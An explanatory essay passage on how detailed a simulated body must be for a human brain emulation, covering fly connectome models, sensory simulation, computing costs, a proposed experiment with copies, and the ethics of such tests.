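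This is much stronger evidence than lifelike swimming alone, because the model could have been wrong about the living brain. The fish also helps explain why an emulated person could have trouble with a flat camera for eyes, since a brain's circuits suit the eyes they developed with.

In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to make a virtual rat's body imitate the movements of real rats. The network wasn't modeled on the wiring of a rat's brain, but its activity predicted activity in two movement areas of the real rats' brains better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Two different systems may therefore develop similar activity because they have to control similar bodies. This is a reason to think the body matters, but it also means that brain-like activity doesn't prove that a model has copied a brain.

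The virtual bodies are still crude. In their review *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) report that many models use rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Modellers often have to guess how much force a command should produce, and the flow of air and water around a body remains hard to simulate.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

The connectome that Eon used covers the brain but leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Rachel Wilson of Harvard University called such maps "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. In June 2026, Wilson and others published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. They found that the neurons controlling a part of the body respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part. A model of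 the brain alone leaves out most of these local loops. Similarly, a scan of only a person's brain would miss what their spinal cord had learned.

In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a similar map of a male fly, which links sight, hearing and smell to the neurons that control movement. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games and robots. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one of the more careful projects, which simulates all 166,700 neurons with Shiu and colleagues' settings, takes visual input from a webcam, and drives a small walking robot. Sensors on the robot feed its motion back to the model's senses of balance and leg position. But the model has 815 motor neurons and the robot takes only two speeds, one for its left legs and one for its right, so most of the detail in the motor neurons' signals never reaches the legs.

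Most of the other projects had weaker links between sensing and acting. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code was available and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly seemed to play Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. It had trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, the trained parts were so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered. Mineault considers building a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

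### Could a simulated fly become unwell?

Real flies can develop something like depression. In 2017 Ariane-Saskia Ries and colleagues repeatedly shook flies over three days. The flies then walked less and tried less often to climb across gaps, but they recovered when the researchers fed them a substance that the body turns into serotonin. Eon's fly could not enter this state, because its synapses do not change with experience and it has no serotonin level that could fall.

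Losing its body could not make the simulated fly unwell either. If all input stopped and the last spikes died away, every neuron's voltage would return to its resting level within a fraction of a second. The fly would then be the same after a simulated year in the dark as after a simulated minute. Because the model cannot change, it could not show the lasting loss of motivation that the Manitoba volunteers had. Its apparent resilience is therefore not evidence that a disembodied human emulation would stay healthy.

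Zanichelli and colleagues say that most brain models still omit the effects of substances such as serotonin and dopamine, and so miss much of what matters for health. Researchers can use a virtual fly to test whether a body lets a brain model find food, but not whether the fly would lose interest in food after a month in a poor body.

Character may be easier to study. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber and colleagues found that some flies consistently walk straighter towards objects than others do. They could partly predict this from how much the wiring of certain visual neurons differed between the two sides of the brain. A connectome might therefore capture some of what makes one fly different from another. To test this, researchers would need to film a fly before scanning its brain, then check whether a model built from the scan behaved more like that fly than like others. Zanichelli and colleagues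 note that researchers very rarely have both the wiring and recordings of brain activity from the same animal. The virtual flies that learned to walk did so by imitating other flies' movements.

To study health, researchers could give a model fly hunger, serotonin and synapses that change with experience, then run one copy with a good body and another without one. After a simulated week, they could put both copies in good bodies and compare how they ate, slept and explored. If the copy that had lacked a good body stopped eating or barely moved, that would be a serious warning for human emulation. Normal behavior would be less informative, because people can also become ill through boredom, loneliness or a changed view of themselves, and a fly may not be capable of all three.

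## How detailed must a simulated body be, and how could that be tested?

The people who start the first human emulation will have to choose a body for it before anyone knows how good that body must be. They could build a standard body and expect the brain to adapt, or try to recreate the person's original body.

### A standard body or the person's own

Zanichelli and colleagues set out the cases for rebuilding the original body and for using a standard one. Their evidence for rebuilding the original includes a 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, in which people reached for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hands off course. Their hands followed curved paths at first, but nearly straight ones after hundreds of movements. When the robot stopped pushing, the paths curved the opposite way. The brain had adjusted its commands to the forces on the arm,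 so an emulated person with unfamiliar arms would probably miss things at first. But the experiment also shows how quickly adults adapt, which supports using a standard body at least as much.

The argument from body chemistry is harder to answer, because someone whose simulated body used average hormone levels instead of their own might become calmer or more irritable than before.

McKenzie defends the standard body in the essay *Embodied Brain* by separating states from traits. A state, such as a depressive episode, usually passes, while a trait, such as shyness or honesty, lasts for years and shows in many situations. McKenzie argues that only the brain holds traits, because surgeons replace hearts and livers, and doctors replace thyroid hormone, without giving anyone a new personality. A difficult case for this view is someone born with a pancreas that releases too much insulin, who becomes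 irritable after going too long without food, because friends might consider the irritability part of that person's character. McKenzie guesses that most such people would welcome a new pancreas and still feel like themselves.

That is a reasonable answer about identity, but it doesn't settle whether the person would be healthy. Depression, panic and confusion are states in McKenzie's sense, so a standard body could preserve every trait and still make someone ill. McKenzie also considers the objection that people may cope with losing one organ or sense only because they keep the others. No real case tests this, yet McKenzie thinks the remaining uncertainty is very low. That seems too confident, given how heavily locked-in patients and people without proprioception rely on the signals they have left.

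Engineers could combine the two approaches. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers can fit a model of muscles and bones to one individual using MRI scans and recordings of muscle activity. A clinic could also measure the person's eyesight, hearing and hormone levels over several days before the brain scan. Engineers would then copy the measured features and use standard parts for the rest. Someone who died suddenly would get a more standard body than someone who had planned to be emulated.

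### What each sense needs

For vision, the simulator has to send signals along about a million nerve fibres from each eye and change them whenever the eyes move. Sandberg told Gizmodo that people see by jumping their gaze from one object to another, so simply projecting patterns onto the visual cortex would not reproduce normal sight. Game software can already draw the scene well, but engineers would also have to simulate the retina and match each of its signals to the right fibre. The brain's visual areas form a map of what the eyes see, and McKenzie expects such maps to guide the matching. But neighbouring fibres carry different kinds of signal, some for brightening and some for dimming, so a fibre's position on the map would not be enough to match it to the right signal.

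People learn to judge how high up a sound comes from by the way the folds of their own outer ears alter it. In 1998 Paul Hofman and colleagues changed the shape of adults' ears with moulds. The adults became very poor at judging this, relearned the skill over several weeks, and could still use their natural ears when the moulds came out. Sandberg suggests imitating the ear's effect with sound processing instead of simulating its mechanics. Engineers who had measured a person's ears beforehand could spare the emulated person this relearning.

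Simulated touch needs very frequent updates, perhaps around 1,000 a second according to Sandberg and Bostrom. If the simulator checked for contact 100 times a second, a hand moving at one metre a second could sink a centimetre into a table before the table pushed back. At 1,000 checks a second, it would sink a millimetre at most. The simulator also has to produce the fine vibrations people feel when they run a finger over cloth or wood. Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones because they change shape under the hand.

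Proprioception takes less work to simulate, but the simulator still has to turn limb positions into realistic nerve signals, and the brain constantly adjusts the sensitivity of the muscles' stretch sensors. The limbs also need realistic weight. Sandberg points out that a body without momentum would probably move too fast to control.

Simulating the sense of balance requires very little computing. The simulator has to model the fluid in the small canals of the inner ear and the pull of gravity on two organs beside them. Mistakes would be unpleasant, though, because the brain uses these signals to keep the gaze steady as the head turns, and people often feel sick when what they see doesn't match the signals from their inner ears.

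A simple model of moving air might be enough to simulate smell, because odours change slowly and people are poor at locating them. Connecting the simulated odours to the emulated brain would be hard, though, because humans have about 350 working types of smell receptor, and engineers would need to know which types each substance activates and where those types send their signals. After having Covid-19, some people found that coffee or onions smelled foul, and some of them ate less and lost weight. A badly connected simulator might cause the same problems. Taste involves only a handful of receptor types, but flavour also depends on smell and texture, so simulating a convincing meal would require a detailed model of the physics of food in the mouth.

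The simulator can produce pain by activating pain nerves whenever a force or temperature becomes dangerous. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the pain of inflammation may be unnecessary. Leaving out this kind of pain, such as that of a sore throat, seems safer than leaving out all pain.

The level of detail needed is most uncertain for the internal organs. Simple models can already calculate blood oxygen levels, which might be enough to make an emulated person feel the effects of exertion. Sandberg would leave out the spleen and the detailed mechanics of the intestine. He expects hormone levels to be easy to compute but thinks it will be hard to find out what controls hormone production.

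### What it would cost to compute

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each part in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second.

| Part | Estimate in 2008 (teraflops) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Body | About 100 | About 600 soft muscles |
| Sight | 518 to 1,037 | Complete realistic pictures, 30 times a second |
| Sound | Up to 16 | All the air in a room 2 metres long, wide and high |
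| Convincing surroundings | Several hundred | All the senses together |
| Brain | 1,000,000 | A network of simple spiking neurons |

The figure for sight is higher than the total for the surroundings because the simulator could save work by drawing fine detail only where the person is looking. The computation needed for sound grows with the volume of air. A living room of 50 cubic metres would need about 100 teraflops by the same method, though other ways to calculate echoes need less.

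The estimate of the computing power needed for the body comes from a model of 30 upper-limb muscles, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame. With 20 times as many muscles, each frame would take 4,800 seconds, so producing 24 frames a second would need about 115,000 processors. At one billion operations a second each, they would supply 115 teraflops. Sandberg and Bostrom put the processor's speed at a few billion operations a second, which would raise the total to several hundred teraflops.

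Even so, computers have improved so much that simulating the body is now a small expense. Suppose the body and its surroundings need a total of 600 teraflops. In 2008 that was more than half the power of the fastest supercomputer, which cost about $100 million. Now 600 teraflops is only 0.03 per cent of the power of El Capitan, a supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.74 million teraflops. They also describe a cluster of 100,000 AI chips with a theoretical peak of over 100 million teraflops, or about 1,000 per chip. In theory, one such chip could simulate the body and its surroundings. Physics calculations usually need more numerical precision than AI calculations and rarely reach the peak speed, so a few dozen chips might be more realistic.

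These figures assume the emulation runs at natural speed. Running it 100 times faster would take 100 times the computing power, and its sense of touch would need 100,000 updates a second. Passing data between chips that quickly could be harder than doing the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold over the same interval.

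Engineers can already simulate much of the body's mechanics with free software, such as OpenSim, which models muscles and bones, and MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics. They are therefore more likely to give an emulated person a poor body out of ignorance than to save money.

### Are convincing surroundings only for the long term?

Sandberg and Bostrom think convincing surroundings might matter only for long-term mental health. They suggest that existing game worlds could be enough for early testing, though people would probably find them confining or dull.

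An emulated person could probably tolerate crude graphics for a while, since people happily spend hours in games that look nothing like real life. Other faults would cause trouble much sooner. The timing has to be right from the start, because late signals can stop a hand from feeling like the person's own. A conflict between sight and balance can also make people sick within minutes.

Realism is also not enough to keep someone well. The Manitoba volunteers who were only confined to a small room for a week had real surroundings, but their alpha rhythm still slowed. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which reports a talk in which Sandberg discussed the ethics of emulation, suggests that simple virtual worlds may be too boring. More realistic scenery would not fix that, so a plain virtual town with places to go and people to meet might be healthier than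 a perfect copy of one room.

### An experiment with copies

Emulation would allow an experiment that psychologists can't do with living people. Engineers could save an emulated person's state, start several copies from it, and change one part of the simulated body in half of them. All the copies would begin with the same memories, habits and mood.

The engineers should also give each copy its own random noise, about as strong as the noise in a living brain. If two copies had the same body, surroundings and random numbers, a digital computer could make them behave identically forever. Giving one copy a single extra hair might then send their lives in different directions, because small differences grow in a chaotic system. The engineers would see a large effect unrelated to how useful the hair was. With separate noise, even copies with the same body would drift apart, as the original person's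 possible futures might have.

The effect of the body is whatever drift remains after subtracting this ordinary drift:

excess divergence = mean distance between copies with different bodies − mean distance between copies with the same body

Here "distance" means how differently two copies behave. For example, suppose three copies have normal hands and three have hands without touch. After three months, the engineers count how many hours a week each copy spends with other people. These numbers are invented:

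| Body | Hours with other people |
|---|---|
| Normal hands | 20, 22, 24 |
| Hands without touch | 15, 17, 19 |

Within each group, the three pairs of copies differ by 2, 2 and 4 hours, a mean of about 2.7. The nine pairs with different bodies differ by 5 hours on average, so the excess divergence is about 2.3 hours.

Luck could easily produce this result. Six copies can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and the actual division gives the largest excess of the ten. If touch made no difference, that would happen one time in ten. Twelve copies can be divided into two groups of six in 462 ways, so an equally clean separation there would be much stronger evidence.

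A serious test would also cover sleep, memory, mood, speech and generosity. To combine the results, the engineers could divide each difference by how much the original person varied from week to week, then take the average. If this person's weekly social hours had a standard deviation of 4, an excess of 2.3 hours would be about 0.6 of their normal variation. The average should leave out tasks that the change directly impairs, because a copy with numb hands will be worse at sewing even if their character hasn't changed.

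Changing one sense at a time could miss harmful combinations, such as the immobility and constant light and noise that together made the Manitoba volunteers worse at judging depth. Testing every combination of two changes takes four groups, and ten changes would take 1,024. Adding more copies of one person also can't replace testing different people, because the copies might reveal nothing about how someone else would cope.

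Tests must compare the copies with the person they came from, as well as with each other. If every copy lacked cortisol, they might all be equally depressed and still show an excess divergence of zero.

### Why both friends and clinicians should judge

The original person can't take part in that comparison, because the scan destroys the brain. The team would need months of records from before the scan, including medical tests, recordings of conversations and notes on everyday habits.

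Existing tests of brain models were not designed to show how detailed a simulated body must be. ZAPBench measures how well models of zebrafish larvae predict 30 seconds of brain activity from the 10 seconds before. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass by behaving just like a real one. A virtual beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this more a concept than a finished test. It also leaves out the animal's internal workings, so a well-trained interface between brain and body might let the wrong brain pass, much as the worm's nervous system seemed to make a fly's body walk.

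For an emulated person, the nearest equivalent is the opinion of people who knew them. A sister might notice within minutes that a copy of her brother no longer teases anyone. But she might want him back so badly that she explains away odd behaviour, or she might get used to a slow decline. She could also mistake a stiff simulated face for coldness.

Clinical tests can detect memory loss or hallucinations that friends overlook, but they usually compare a person with the general population. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, a common threshold for further assessment is 10. A copy whose score rose from 1 to 9 would stay below that threshold, though the family might see a much sadder person. The PHQ-9 also asks about appetite and tiredness, so a body without hunger or fatigue could change the score without any change in mood.

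The copies should also describe how they feel, but the team can't rely on that alone. McKenzie warns that people have an interest in believing they are still themselves, and recommends measuring memory and behaviour and asking others where possible. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes a respondent who made the related point that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would be enthusiastic too.

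Neither friends nor clinicians should know which body a copy has. Friends could talk to each copy through the same face and voice and compare its behaviour with old recordings of the person. The team should accept a body only if friends recognise the person and the clinical results fall within that person's normal range, since a copy can pass one test and fail the other.

### An experiment that could harm its subject

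An experiment can only show that an inadequate simulated body makes people ill by making someone ill. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers what researchers may do to an emulated animal or person. As MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* explains, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treating it accordingly. By that rule, depriving an emulated person of touch for three months needs as much justification as doing it to a living volunteer.

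In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that wants to be sure an emulation called Emma will serve human interests. The company exposes her to bereavement and social exclusion, deceives her about where she is, and repeatedly erases her memory. Testing simulated bodies has a different aim but could involve some of the same wrongs, including suffering, confinement, deception and the destruction of unwanted copies. Bradley and Saad claim that treating emulations ethically would be very hard, but not that it is impossible.

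Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers might protect emulated animals from pain by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Either measure would spoil an experiment on pain, and neither would prevent boredom, confusion or despair, which are more likely than pain in most tests of a simulated body.

If a copy became ill, engineers could delete it and restart from a backup, but this would not undo what the copy had suffered. Sandberg describes losing only the memories since the last backup as a partial death that may not be as bad as an ordinary one. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is death. Others think deletion may be acceptable if the memories persist. Deleting the copy in this experiment would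 erase three months of memories, so even the second group might not accept it.

The alternative is to give every copy a good body afterwards and let it live. An experiment with 12 copies would then create 12 people to support, some of whom might stay ill. Sandberg foresees large numbers of emulation "patients" who need many resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Engineers could pause them until somebody found a treatment, but if nobody ever did, this would be much like ending their lives.

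The original person could consent before the scan, and every copy would remember having agreed. But a copy might change its mind after a week with numb hands. It would need a way to stop the test even if it couldn't speak or move, perhaps by producing a particular pattern of brain activity. In the talk that io9 covered, Sandberg warned that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes.

Giving the copies a way to stop the experiment could itself affect the results, since a panic button was one of the cues that led Orne and Scheibe's students to report symptoms. Giving all the copies the same button and instructions would at least keep the button from creating a difference between the groups. The engineers also must not edit a copy's mind to keep it willing to take part. Bradley and Saad argue that consent is morally objectionable if it depends on earlier deception or brainwashing.

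Independent clinicians should be able to stop the test too, because whoever runs the computer controls the copies' bodies, surroundings and survival. Chomanski (2022) notes in *Sims and Vulnerability* that researchers have written less about the vulnerability of emulated minds than about other ethical issues. Carboncopies is developing an ethics framework for whole brain emulation.

Some questions don't require emulated people. Sandberg suggests that living people could study the effects of gut bacteria by changing their own. Experiments could also start with emulated animals, but his principle protects them too. He points out that a virtual mouse with a poor sense of smell would have an impaired life.

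When human tests begin, every emulation should start with the best body available. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, and if emulations are unwell even in a good body, the team won't know whether the body or the scan is at fault. Once an emulated person has stayed well for a long time, the engineers could make one sense slightly coarser for a day, then for a week, and restore it at the first sign of trouble. This would show how much detail they could safely remove, but not what a year with only a text channel would do to someone, and a test of that would be hard to justify.
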